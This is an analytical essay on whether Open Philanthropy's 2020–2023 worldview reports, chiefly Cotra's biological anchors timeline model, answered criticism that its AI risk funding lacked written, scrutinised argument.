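# Did Open Philanthropy's worldview reports answer the charge that AI prioritization lacked written argument?

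## The funder, its early AI grants and the reports that came later

Open Philanthropy was an American philanthropic funder that began paying for work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in 2015 and became the largest source of money for that work. It has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025. Its early view of how soon powerful AI might arrive relied heavily on undocumented conversations, and critics charged that money and careers were going to AI risk before anyone had written out the arguments and exposed them to scrutiny. Between 2020 and 2023, its staff published long reports on when such AI might arrive and whether it could cause a catastrophe. Whether those reports answer the charge depends a good deal on what the funder decided in which year, and what it had in writing at the time.

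### The money and the movement around it

The organization grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-founded in 2007. GiveWell (2017) traces it to a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent of GiveWell in June 2017, and Karnofsky led it for years before leaving in 2024. By the time it changed its name, it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). Nearly all of this money came from Tuna and Moskovitz. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, the chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), put the share from other donors at about 15% for 2024, the year the organization began working with them in earnest. In the years most relevant to this report, a small staff therefore advised essentially a single donor.

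Open Philanthropy was also a major supporter of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the movement among the causes that Tuna and Moskovitz have funded through the organization. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave about $7.5 million to the movement's own institutions, roughly half of it to the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on choosing careers. Its AI work overlapped with the movement from the start. Karnofsky observed in 2016 that most of the few organizations working on AI risk had ties to effective altruism, and that few of their people had much experience in mainstream AI research. Open Philanthropy's judgment about AI could therefore affect the career advice young people received as well as its own grants, which is why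 the charge concerns both careers and money.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 comparison based partly on best guesses from public information, puts Coefficient Giving's grants for AI safety at about $400 million in 2025. The next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, moved about $60 million, and all the others together come to well under half of Coefficient Giving's figure. When one funder provides such a large share of the money, a mistake in its reasoning is hard for anyone else to offset. There is no other funder of similar size that could decline to fund a field it finds unpersuasive, or back projects that Coefficient Giving has turned down.

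### How the funder chose causes

Open Philanthropy compared causes on three criteria. Berger defined a cause as important if it substantially affects many individuals. It is neglected if others, especially other philanthropists, give it little attention relative to its importance. It is tractable if a funder can find clear opportunities to support progress. A cause can do well on one criterion and fail on another. For example, a donor may have little to add on a vast problem that governments already spend heavily on.

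The case for AI under these headings dates from May 2016. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, rated the cause as extremely high in importance, high in neglectedness and reasonable in tractability.

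On importance, he estimated with moderate confidence that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10%, and with high confidence that it was at least 1%. He expected the effects to be good on the whole, but he saw risks of misuse and of accidents in which capable systems pursue badly specified goals. He did not think a globally catastrophic accident was likely overall. He argued from expected value, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. He thought the stakes were so much higher than those of the American policy causes he had examined that they more than made up for a 10% chance of mattering within 20 years.

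Neglectedness was the easiest of the three to show. Companies and universities were spending heavily on AI, but only a handful of small organizations worked on its risks. Karnofsky knew of no private funder of comparable size except Elon Musk, whose attention had moved to the newly founded OpenAI. Tractability had long been his main reservation. He had thought transformative AI would use methods so different from those of 2016 that early technical work would be wasted. He changed his mind partly because, if there was a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, this objection was much weaker for that scenario, which was the one he cared about most. Conversations about open technical problems had also convinced him that there was useful work to do whenever it arrived.

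The estimate of timing therefore mattered under two of the three headings. Karnofsky said that if he had thought the 20-year probability negligible, AI would still have been a focus area, but he would not have ranked it so highly.

### Grants and decisions, 2015 to 2021

The first public document was Open Philanthropy's 2015 write-up *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, classed as a "shallow investigation", meaning a brief look to decide whether an area deserves more research. Staff had been talking since 2011 with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit devoted to AI risk. They also drew on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published conversations with three senior computer scientists, and two scientific advisers, Dario Amodei (then at Baidu, later the head of Anthropic) and Jacob Steinhardt. They called the argument about losing control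 of advanced AI highly speculative, and said that some of their judgments rested on reading and informal conversations they could not easily summarize. The field had little money at this point, and the Institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford each had an annual budget of about $1 million. That same year Open Philanthropy first funded the field by adding money to a round of research grants from the Future of Life Institute, for which Musk had given $10 million.

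In 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority. Karnofsky called this a bigger "bet" than the organization was placing on any other focus area that year, measured in senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. He acknowledged much room for debate about the decision and promised a formal review of progress in about a year.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced $30 million for OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years, and a seat for Karnofsky on OpenAI's board. Each yearly installment was about five times the combined budgets of the two institutes just mentioned. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky put the AI total for all of 2017 at about $40 million, twice what went to either criminal justice reform or farm animal welfare. Another $6.5 million of that total went to three grants for technical safety research, to the Machine Intelligence Research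 Institute and to groups at Berkeley and Stanford.

The reviews for the next two years list the leading AI grants but give no total. The largest was a five-year grant to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research center at Georgetown University. Karnofsky counted it in the review of 2018, although the recommendation came in 2019. The choice of year for a single multi-year grant can therefore move a large sum from one year's figures to another's.

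*Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a 2022 analysis of the funder's grants database written as part of a work trial at the research group Epoch, covers 107 AI grants. A straight line fitted to the annual totals for 2015 to 2021 rises by about $9 million a year, in 2020 dollars. The line accounts for only 42% of the variation between years, and with seven data points the trend falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The published projection for 2025 implies that the line rises from roughly $3 million in 2015 to just under $60 million in 2021, and that the seven-year total is a little over $200 million. Open Philanthropy's program page, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, gives a later tally of more than 320 grants and over $450 million.

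### The plan to write the arguments down

In 2017 Open Philanthropy published long reports examining premises of two of its grant programs. Its researcher David Roodman studied whether releasing prisoners increases crime, for the criminal justice program, and his colleague Ajeya Cotra studied whether hens fare better in cage-free systems, for the animal welfare program. Karnofsky presented both reports as deep examinations of assumptions behind the grants. AI received more money that year than either program, but for AI he reported an internal review of the grants made so far and no public study of the same kind.

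In 2019, Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* announced a new function, tentatively named "worldview investigations", to "examine and document" debatable views that played a key role in how the organization ranked causes, and to seek more debate on them internally and externally. His one example was the view that transformative AI had a nontrivial likelihood of arriving by 2036. Staff were to identify such views, study the arguments for and against them, and produce resources to help outsiders understand and criticize the organization's thinking. Karnofsky wanted the key views to face "maximal critical scrutiny", and said it would be a major benefit if the work changed the organization's mind or the minds of people who disagreed with it.

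This is close to what the critics were asking for. For the first year, Open Philanthropy aimed only for fairly thorough write-ups of one or two beliefs, "not necessarily public-ready". Nick Beckstead led the work, with several others.

The work went slowly, and in the next annual review, *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* (dated 1 May 2020 in Coefficient Giving's blog archive), Karnofsky called it significantly more challenging than expected. The questions spanned several fields but didn't fit the methods of any, so each researcher had to learn several literatures without becoming expert in them and keep deciding which sub-questions deserved serious effort. The team had begun with several questions about AI risk but had since narrowed to one, whether there was a strong case for a reasonable likelihood of transformative AI within the next couple of decades, and had three drafts. The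 closest thing to a finished public investigation was still a report on an unrelated subject, which beings matter morally.

### The reports

Over the following three years, four researchers published seven reports on AI and its background. Roodman studied the long-run growth of the world economy. Joe Carlsmith wrote first on the computing power of the human brain and later on power-seeking AI, meaning AI that gains or keeps power to further its goals, in ways its designers did not intend. Cotra's "biological anchors" report used comparisons with the brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system. Tom Davidson, whom the team hired for this work, wrote three reports. In one, on "semi-informative priors", he considered what someone should expect if they knew the record of other research efforts but set aside the details of progress in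 AI. The other two covered economic growth and "takeoff", meaning how quickly AI goes from moderately to extremely capable.

| Author | Date | Question | Headline answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | June 2020 | What does the record of world output since 10,000 BCE imply about future growth? | The fitted curve goes to infinity around 2047. Roodman reads this as a sign of instability, and not as a literal forecast |
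| Carlsmith | September 2020 | How much computing power would match the human brain? | More likely than not, 10¹⁵ basic arithmetic operations a second would be enough |
| Cotra | September 2020 (draft) | When will it become affordable to train a transformative model? | Even odds by about 2050 |
| Davidson | March 2021 | What probability of human-level AI does the history of other research efforts support? | About 8% by 2036 |
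| Davidson | June 2021 | Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth? | Growth at about ten times recent rates is plausible by 2100, if AI can replace workers in most jobs |
| Carlsmith | 2021 (long version), 2023 (shorter essay) | Will power-seeking AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2070? | About 5% at first; above 10% in a revision of 2022 |
| Davidson | 2023 | Once AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, how long until it can automate all of them? | About three years, as a median |

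Six of the seven reports concern how soon powerful AI might come, how fast it might advance, or what growth might look like. Only Carlsmith's report on power-seeking directly addresses whether such AI would be dangerous. Some staff also wrote about the danger less formally. Karnofsky published a long series of essays on his personal blog from 2021, and Cotra argued in 2022 that an AI takeover was more likely than not if companies raced ahead with the most straightforward training methods.

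All of this work presents its authors' own views. When Open Philanthropy listed its staff's main writings on AI in October 2024, it said that they did not represent an "institutional view", that no such view existed, and that program staff and grantees often disagreed with one another. The disclaimer is reasonable for a research staff that wants to argue freely, but it fits poorly with the 2019 plan to document debatable views that "we hold" and that drove the choice of causes. Open Philanthropy sets its budget as an institution, even where the opinions behind it are personal. A critic who refuted Cotra's median or Carlsmith's 5% would still have to find out how far the grants had depended on that number.

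## What the charge said and what would count as an answer

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who wanted more work on AI risk, made a clear early statement of the charge in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), a talk at a London conference for effective altruists. He argued that the movement had done too little to analyze its case for prioritizing AI. He returned to the subject in a long interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, published in July 2020. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, an online question-and-answer thread that followed, he said he had recorded the interview about a year earlier. Both the talk and the interview therefore predate every report in the table above.

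### Garfinkel's complaint

In the talk, Garfinkel began with an argument he thought had intuitive appeal. Future generations matter a great deal, technology will reshape their world, and AI will probably reshape it more than most other technologies, so people who care about the future should work on AI. Garfinkel largely accepted the premises but denied that the conclusion follows. Someone in England in 1780 might have foreseen that industry would change everything and still have had no way to make industrialization go better for people living today. Anyone arguing for work on AI now has to show what Garfinkel called leverage, meaning that the outcome could go more than one way and that something people do today would have a lasting good effect on it.

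He then looked for arguments that this leverage exists. AI might make war between great powers more likely, but hardly anyone had studied how much. Early decisions about AI might become permanent, but few choices in history have lasted for centuries and had effects that anyone could have foreseen. He found more developed arguments about a catastrophic accident with a system that nobody can control, but even these came mostly from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

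Most of that work came before the rise of deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI, and Garfinkel had trouble applying it to deep learning systems. In the standard story, one system leaps far ahead of all others, its makers give it a simple goal, and it pursues the goal to disastrous lengths. He saw no clear reason to expect the leap. Developers of machine learning systems also tend to choose a goal or a form of feedback first, rather than last, and the system becomes more capable as it trains. Such systems already learn behavior that no one can specify exactly, like recognizing a face, so it was unclear to him why human preferences should be so much harder to learn.

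By the time of the interview, the detailed arguments no longer persuaded him. The newer arguments, which he found more plausible, amounted to "a couple of blog posts", and he thought people assumed that private documents filled the gaps. He wanted longer treatments of the newer arguments, individuals' written cases for working on AI, and debates carried through to a conclusion. In the talk he had proposed an easy first step, which was to ask people worried about AI exactly which reasons they found compelling and help them write these up. When he tried this himself, the reasons were quite diverse, and many were ideas that people had meant to turn into blog posts but never had.

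Garfinkel still told the London audience that AI safety and governance ranked well above most areas they might choose, partly because fewer than a hundred people were working on them with a focus on the very long term. He knew of no cause with a decisive case for improving the far future, although he thought work on nuclear war and pandemic risks had a clearer minimum value. He later added that the movement might have put about the right amount of money and talent into AI even if its reasoning had been poor.

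Garfinkel directed his complaint at a whole community, including people choosing careers, rather than at Open Philanthropy in particular. He mentioned the foundation in the talk only to note that about 5% of its grants went to AI, as evidence that the commitment was still fairly small. I think it is fair to extend his complaint to the foundation, because it supplied so much of the money and because Karnofsky had described a similar gap in its published reasoning two years before the talk.

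### Four versions of the charge

People who say that AI lacked written argument can mean several different things, and each calls for different evidence:

- Nothing was written. Garfinkel never went this far, since he named the book and the essays he was criticizing.
- What was written was not what people relied on. Garfinkel said that many arguments existed only in private conversation or "inside people's heads", and that he could not judge how good they were.
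- Skeptics had not examined the case. He noted that many AI researchers dismissed it, but that very few experts had gone through it point by point and written down where they thought it failed.
- Scrutiny was out of proportion to the money and careers involved. He argued that the size of the bet should depend on the strength of the arguments, most of which nobody had yet worked out in detail.

He also warned of "justification drift", in which a community stays interested in AI while its reasons change. He admitted to some of this himself, having moved from worrying mainly about accidents to worrying relatively more about instability. Such a change can be sensible, but it makes the second complaint harder to dismiss, because people who keep a conclusion after dropping their original reasons may never have held it for those reasons.

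### What was on paper by 2016

The claim that nothing was written is false, since Bostrom's book came out in 2014. Open Philanthropy's 2015 write-up recommended the book as the most detailed argument for one particular risk, without endorsing all of it. It also gave reasons for doubt. Advanced AI might not take the form of an agent that picks actions to achieve a goal. Narrower systems might change the world first and alter the nature of the risk. Progress past the human level might also be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to go from rivaling the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. Garfinkel raised a similar doubt about sudden leaps in 2018.

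Karnofsky then made the case for prioritizing AI in two posts in May 2016. In supporting documents, Luke Muehlhauser, a staff researcher and former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed AI forecasts and the history of failed predictions, and Daniel Dewey, whom the foundation had engaged to map the field, listed recent advances. On one standard image recognition test, for example, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained human. All of this was public before the $30 million grant to OpenAI.

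The supporting documents included *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser 2015), a short study for which Muehlhauser did no literature search, relying instead on several years of following the field. His answer to the question in the title was "Very little." The best survey he knew of had polled the hundred most-cited living AI scientists about when machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. Muehlhauser's own 70% confidence interval ran from 10 to 120 years. These estimates are compatible with Karnofsky's 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, but they are too imprecise to establish it.

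Muehlhauser also reported that almost no forecaster explained their reasoning in enough detail for someone else to find the number they disagreed about. When he seemed to change a person's mind about part of their model, their overall estimate rarely moved. He suspected that the estimate had never depended on the parts under discussion, and acknowledged that the same might be true of his own forecasts. This is the complaint about reliance, and a member of the foundation's staff made it in one of the documents supporting the foundation's decision.

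### What Karnofsky conceded

In the post on timelines, Karnofsky wrote that surveys and trends in computing power were not his main reasons. He gave more weight to an exercise in which three technical advisors (Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah) listed "core open problems" in AI, meaning kinds of human reasoning that researchers had not yet reproduced. They then considered how many problems there were, whether the solutions might overlap, and whether extensions of deep learning could address them. The list did not look especially long, and no item on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the views of the people working on the list pointed to a probability of at least 10% within 20 years.

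All three advisors were close friends whom Karnofsky had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and all were fairly early in their careers. He said they were not a representative sample. Three other researchers had joined the work by then, and the group had not decided whether to publish its list of problems. Karnofsky said that a longer and more varied list, or different probabilities from the advisors, would have lowered his estimate considerably. His conclusion depended on both the list and the probabilities, and outsiders could not inspect either.

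He acknowledged this too. Near the end of the post, he marked which parts of his argument a reader could check. Anyone could search for surveys and trends and verify his reading of them, but he thought these alone would not justify his view. He did not expect outside readers to agree with him on the open problems, because the only way he could see for them to do so was to become technical experts or build their own relationships of trust with technical advisors. He did not think the post could realistically be highly convincing, because his view rested on "a large number of undocumented conversations".

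In the companion post on the philanthropic opportunity, Karnofsky listed an "echo chamber" among his reservations, the worry that his closest advisors and the effective altruism movement might be reinforcing one another's belief in the cause. He did not think the concern fatal and had made some effort to test it. Staff asked to speak with 35 AI researchers they did not already know well, looking especially for skeptics, and 25 agreed. About three-quarters of those 25 were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. Staff met fewer strong skeptics than they had expected, and the conversations left Karnofsky slightly more positive about the cause.

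I would not put much weight on that last result. A few prominent researchers whom the staff expected to be highly skeptical declined to talk. Most of those who did talk had spent little time thinking about the risks, and many of the conversations were short. The conversations were all confidential, so readers can't see what objections came up or how good the replies were. The exercise was a reasonable way for a funder to look for obvious mistakes, but a much weaker test than having a critic work through a written argument.

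Karnofsky had once been such a critic. In 2012 he published a long case against the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, arguing among other things that future AI might work as a tool that answers questions rather than an agent with goals. He took the lack of expert support for the Institute as a sign that experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he wrote in 2016, explains why he gave up this view. *Superintelligence* won more respect than he had predicted, the published criticisms of it struck him as weak, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. Reports from a conference on the subject in early 2015 strengthened this impression. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that experts were silent because they had not engaged with the question.

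This is a plausible reading of the silence, but the case for AI would be better tested if experts had tried to refute it and failed. The 2015 write-up contains a more doubtful version of the same inference, in which neither interpretation of an open letter could have made the foundation less worried. Many prominent researchers had signed the letter, which called for work to make AI safe and beneficial. If they meant to support research on losing control of AI, staff saw that as a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they did not, staff saw the signatures as a sign that experts were not paying attention, which was also a reason for concern.

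Others in the field shared the concern about missing critics. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a friendly response to the talk, includes the line "We have no good critics." That is a little overstated. In Garfinkel's question-and-answer thread, the writer Wei Dai objected that people on the web forum LessWrong, himself included, had noticed many flaws in the classic arguments. Garfinkel agreed that good critiques existed, citing Robin Hanson and Katja Grace as examples of people who had written them more than a decade before. But he thought people had put too little energy into criticizing the arguments in the years just after Bostrom's book, and had deferred too much to one another.

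Another participant in Garfinkel's thread disagreed with much of his account of how opinion had changed, but clearly remembered the deference. In 2016 and 2017, this person recalled, people pored over brief, cryptic remarks they had heard second- or third-hand. One rumor was that "people at OpenAI" expected powerful AI soon, and nobody seemed to know which people or how soon. This is one person's memory, but it is an example of the reliance on private opinion that published reports could in principle replace.

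### Less explanation of individual grants

Four months after the AI posts, Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that Open Philanthropy would no longer write in detail about every grant. Open Philanthropy's *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant* confirms that until then it had normally published in-depth accounts of most grants. The foundation would still describe some grants at length, publish annual reviews and keep a public database, with rare exceptions for sensitive cases.

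The change covered every cause, and several of the reasons for it were not specific to AI. Public write-ups took staff time, and publishing a grantee's plans could help its political opponents. But AI was Karnofsky's main example of a case that was hard to explain. His two posts had taken him more than 70 hours, plus time from many colleagues, and he said they still gave "only a broad outline" of the thinking. They did not offer the kind of thorough justification that GiveWell provides for the charities it recommends. He said the gap between the foundation's reasons and those it could share efficiently was growing rapidly.

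He added that general readers had offered few helpful criticisms because they could not see the full case, and that the foundation relied on the communities that knew each subject best for most of its critical feedback. The first point is somewhat circular, since outsiders who cannot read an argument will not find its mistakes, and their failure to find any then becomes a reason to publish less. For AI risk, the best-informed community also overlapped heavily with the people Karnofsky had in mind when he worried about an echo chamber. After September 2016, readers could no longer expect the foundation to publish its reasons for each grant alongside the amount, so any later reports on its broad beliefs had more to explain.

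### What would count as an answer

The reports were not a reply to the interview, since the worldview investigations were well under way before it appeared. *Technical and Philosophical Questions That Might Affect Our Grantmaking* (Muehlhauser 2017) had already listed research questions whose answers might change the foundation's strategy. The 2018 talk came before Karnofsky announced the investigations, but he probably didn't need it to notice the lack of written argument. Garfinkel later reviewed one of the reports.

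Whether the reports answered the criticism depends on whether they filled the right gaps, not on whether they were written in response to it. Karnofsky's concession and Garfinkel's complaint concerned different gaps. Karnofsky's undocumented conversations were mainly about when transformative AI might arrive. Garfinkel was not much troubled by timing. Asked in 2018 about researchers who thought the danger too distant to work on, he replied that nobody could be very confident about timelines and that he did not find the objection compelling. Even an excellent report on timelines would not resolve his doubts, which were about whether AI would be dangerous in the way people described and whether anyone could do something useful about it so early.

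Later events can't settle the matter. AI has advanced very quickly since 2016, which makes Open Philanthropy's early decision to prioritize it look better. But Garfinkel's complaint was about how Open Philanthropy made that decision, and a poor process can still produce a good decision.

The complaint about proportion is the hardest of the four to test, because there is no agreed measure of how much analysis a given sum of money deserves. Open Philanthropy's 2017 studies for its criminal justice and farm animal welfare programs, both smaller than its AI program that year, provide a rough one. Asking for AI work of at least that depth, early enough to affect later grants and career advice, only holds the foundation to a standard it had already met elsewhere.

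The tests below apply to the written record as a whole. The documents of 2015 and 2016 already pass the first.

| Version of the charge | Test |
|---|---|
| Nothing was written | Did Open Philanthropy publish a case for prioritizing AI, from premises to conclusion, before it made its large grants? |
| What was written was not what people relied on | Can an outsider find in the reports the reasons that moved the funder, and tell which decisions would change if one of those reasons proved wrong? |
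| Skeptics had not examined it | Did qualified doubters, whose income and standing did not depend on the result, write detailed objections to the full arguments, and did the authors answer them or revise their work in public? |
| Scrutiny was out of proportion to money and careers | Did AI receive at least as much published analysis for its share of the money as the foundation's other causes, and did it come in time to affect later grants and career advice? |

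## What the reports put in writing and what they left out

Karnofsky's undocumented conversations of 2016 were mostly about timing, and Open Philanthropy's researchers started their written work on AI with the same subject. In 2018 and early 2019 the foundation was planning to expand its giving so that Tuna and Moskovitz could give away their fortune within their lifetimes, and it had to decide which causes would get most of the extra money. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (2021), Cotra recalled that AI timelines seemed the most urgent of the factual questions that could change the budget. She had meant to write a fairly simple evaluation of the arguments Karnofsky had heard from his technical advisors, but complications kept coming up and the draft grew to more than 200 pages. Its method was quite different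 from the advisors' exercise with open problems.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra estimated when a single project could afford the computation to train a "transformative model". She meant one AI system that would have at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution once many copies of it were at work. She set the threshold at economic growth ten times faster than today's, which would double the world economy about every two and a half years instead of every 25.

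The year training becomes affordable is only a stand-in for the year transformative AI arrives. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), an interview published as a transcript, Cotra explained why the two could differ. Specialized systems might together transform the economy before anyone could train a single general one. A project might also have enough computing power but lack the data or training environments it needed.

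Earlier forecasters, including Ray Kurzweil, expected human-level AI once falling hardware prices made a computer as powerful as the brain cheap, which gave dates between about 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought they had left out much of the cost, because someone with such a computer would still need to find the program to run on it. In machine learning, that means training a system on a very large number of examples. She regarded her report as the first thorough public estimate of what that search would cost.

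All her estimates depend on the brain's own computing power, so her colleague Carlsmith investigated that question separately. His *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain* (2020) summarizes the work, for which he consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimation. The simplest argument for his figure starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each synapse fires about once a second. If one firing does the work of one to ten basic arithmetic operations, the total is around 10¹⁵ operations a second. Neurons may do complicated things internally too, but there are about a thousand times fewer of them, so each would have to do more than a thousand times the work of a synapse to dominate the total. Forecasters had quoted figures like this for decades, but a reader who suspects that the brain does far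 more can now look up the process they have in mind and see why Carlsmith discounted it.

Cotra then asked how much computing power a transformative model would need compared with a brain. It might need only a tenth as much, because it would not have to do everything a person does. But human designs tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, as cameras are compared with eyes, and she allowed a factor of about a hundred for this. Her central guess was therefore that the model would need ten times the brain's computing power, or about 10¹⁶ operations a second.

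#### Six hypotheses about training

The amount of computation needed to train such a model is much less certain. Cotra used six hypotheses, which she called anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), an illustrated summary of her draft. They are estimates for training with the algorithms of 2020.

| Hypothesis | What sets the amount of computation | Central estimate (operations) | Weight |
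|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The activity of one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network that gets feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 35% together with long horizon |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A roughly brain-sized network that gets feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
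| Long horizon | A roughly brain-sized network that gets feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 35% together with short horizon |
| Evolution | The activity of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any of the six would suggest | not given | 10% |

The lifetime and evolution hypotheses are based on counts of biological activity. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years. Cotra's central estimate is much higher because human designs lag behind nature's and because such a low requirement fits badly with experience in machine learning. For evolution, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each with roughly the nervous activity of a tiny worm. A total of 10⁴¹ operations over the 1.2 billion years she allowed works out to a few thousand operations a second for each ancestor.

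The three hypotheses about horizons come from machine learning instead. Larger networks need more examples, and researchers had measured how the number grows with size. But the time each example takes varies widely. A language model's guess at the next word can be checked at once. A system learning StarCraft may have to play for ten minutes before it gets a result, and in evolution an animal lives for years before it either reproduces or fails to. Cotra called this interval the effective horizon length. The total computation is the number of operations per second, multiplied by the seconds in each example and by the number of examples. A horizon of about eight hours, near the middle of the medium range, is about 3 × 10⁴ seconds. At 10¹⁶ operations a second, the table's figure of 3 × 10³⁴ corresponds to about 10¹⁴ examples.

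Cotra gave little weight to the lifetime hypothesis because the machine learning systems of the time needed far more practice than people do to learn the same task. She reduced the weight of the genome hypothesis because researchers did not build systems that way. She also discounted any possibility that would have made a transformative model cheap to train already. She reasoned that somebody would very probably have trained one if it cost a million dollars, but she drew no conclusion from the absence of a model that would cost $30 billion.

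She told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part of the work, and that nearly all her critics had focused on it. Equal weights gave a similar median but had a larger effect on the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years, which mattered more for the foundation's decisions.

#### When the computation becomes affordable

Three trends make the requirement attainable. Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years. Developers also spend more on the largest training run, from about $1 billion in 2025 to a ceiling of 1% of the output of the largest national economy. Cotra told Filan that this spending doubles every two and a half years, which would bring it to the ceiling of roughly $1 trillion around 2050. Epoch AI's summary gives a doubling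 time of two years for spending.

The evidence behind these trends was uneven. For algorithms, Cotra relied mainly on an OpenAI study, which found a 44-fold gain in efficiency at image recognition since 2012, and on an older survey of six fields by the researcher Katja Grace. She also assumed that algorithmic progress would eventually level off, but said she had "basically nothing to go on" about the limits. For hardware, she guessed that the next 80 years would bring six tenfold improvements, half as many as the previous 75.

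This example shows how the parts fit together. It uses the central estimate for the medium horizon, sets all three trends at two and a half years, and assumes that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, a round figure for that year's hardware.

| | 2020 | 2025 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 10²⁰ |
| Largest training budget | not needed | $1 billion | $256 billion |
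| Operations the budget buys | not needed | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10³¹ |
| Operations needed | 3 × 10³⁴ | 7.5 × 10³³ | 2.9 × 10³¹ |

In 2025 the requirement is almost 20 million times what the budget can buy. The gap shrinks by a factor of eight every two and a half years, because each of the three trends contributes a factor of two. The two amounts are nearly equal by 2045 and cross within a few months. If spending doubles every two years instead, they cross about a year and a half earlier. If better algorithms can never cut the requirement by more than a factor of 100, they cross in about 2049.

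The same arithmetic puts the crossing near 2038 for the short horizon and near 2053 for the long one. The three hypotheses that require the least computation have about a third of the total weight and the medium horizon has another 30%, so the halfway point of the distribution lies within the medium horizon's range. In the full model, Cotra also spread each hypothesis over a wide range of values and let the trends slow down. The resulting median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. The model put the probability of transformative AI at about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

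#### What a reader could now check

In 2016, Open Philanthropy made AI a high priority partly because it saw a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Cotra's best guess for that date was 18%. *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes her results under other assumptions. Conservative assumptions give a 2% probability by 2036 and a median of 2090, while aggressive ones give 45% and 2040. Someone who found the conservative assumptions more sensible therefore had grounds to reject the 10% claim.

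Such a reader could also find out which assumption was responsible, because Cotra published the model and a spreadsheet. She changed the inputs during her interview with Filan. Removing all progress in algorithms lowered the chance by 2036 from about 20% to 12%, and making spending double every year raised it to 25%. Readers in 2016 could not do this with the advisors' list of open problems, which was unpublished.

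Cotra's forecast depends less on any of these settings than on her assumption that some amount of computation within her range would be enough for researchers who received it today to work out how to train a transformative model within a few years. She thought new ideas might bring the date forward, but that progress didn't have to wait for them. Someone who gives this assumption a 10% chance can't get a probability above 10% for transformative AI this century from the model, whatever the other inputs. The advisors' 2016 exercise dealt with much the same issue. Cotra stated the assumption explicitly, but her calculation doesn't include the advisors' private reasons for believing something like it.

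Her report was also unusually tentative for such an important document. When she posted it on the web forum LessWrong in September 2020, as *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the estimates were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to spread its key graphics on social media. She later told Filan that she left it as a draft because the project had worn her out and because some people she respected feared that a polished version would attract attention and encourage more investment in AI. The second reason is a real concern for a funder worried about fast progress. But releasing the report so quietly also meant that the fullest public argument about timing first reached people who already followed the subject.

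Karnofsky did come to rely on the work. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, his 2021 lay summary, he called it the forecast he found most informative, with some caveats. Its median now looks too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later retrospective, puts most current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

### Checks from history and economics

Cotra's model was detailed and could go wrong in many places. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report by her colleague, offers a check that uses much less information. Davidson estimated the chance of human-level AI from the position of someone who knew when AI research began, how much effort had gone into it and that it had not yet succeeded, but knew nothing about recent systems. He treated the research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. He based his initial estimate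 of that chance on the record of other ambitious research efforts, known as reference classes, and lowered it after each failure.

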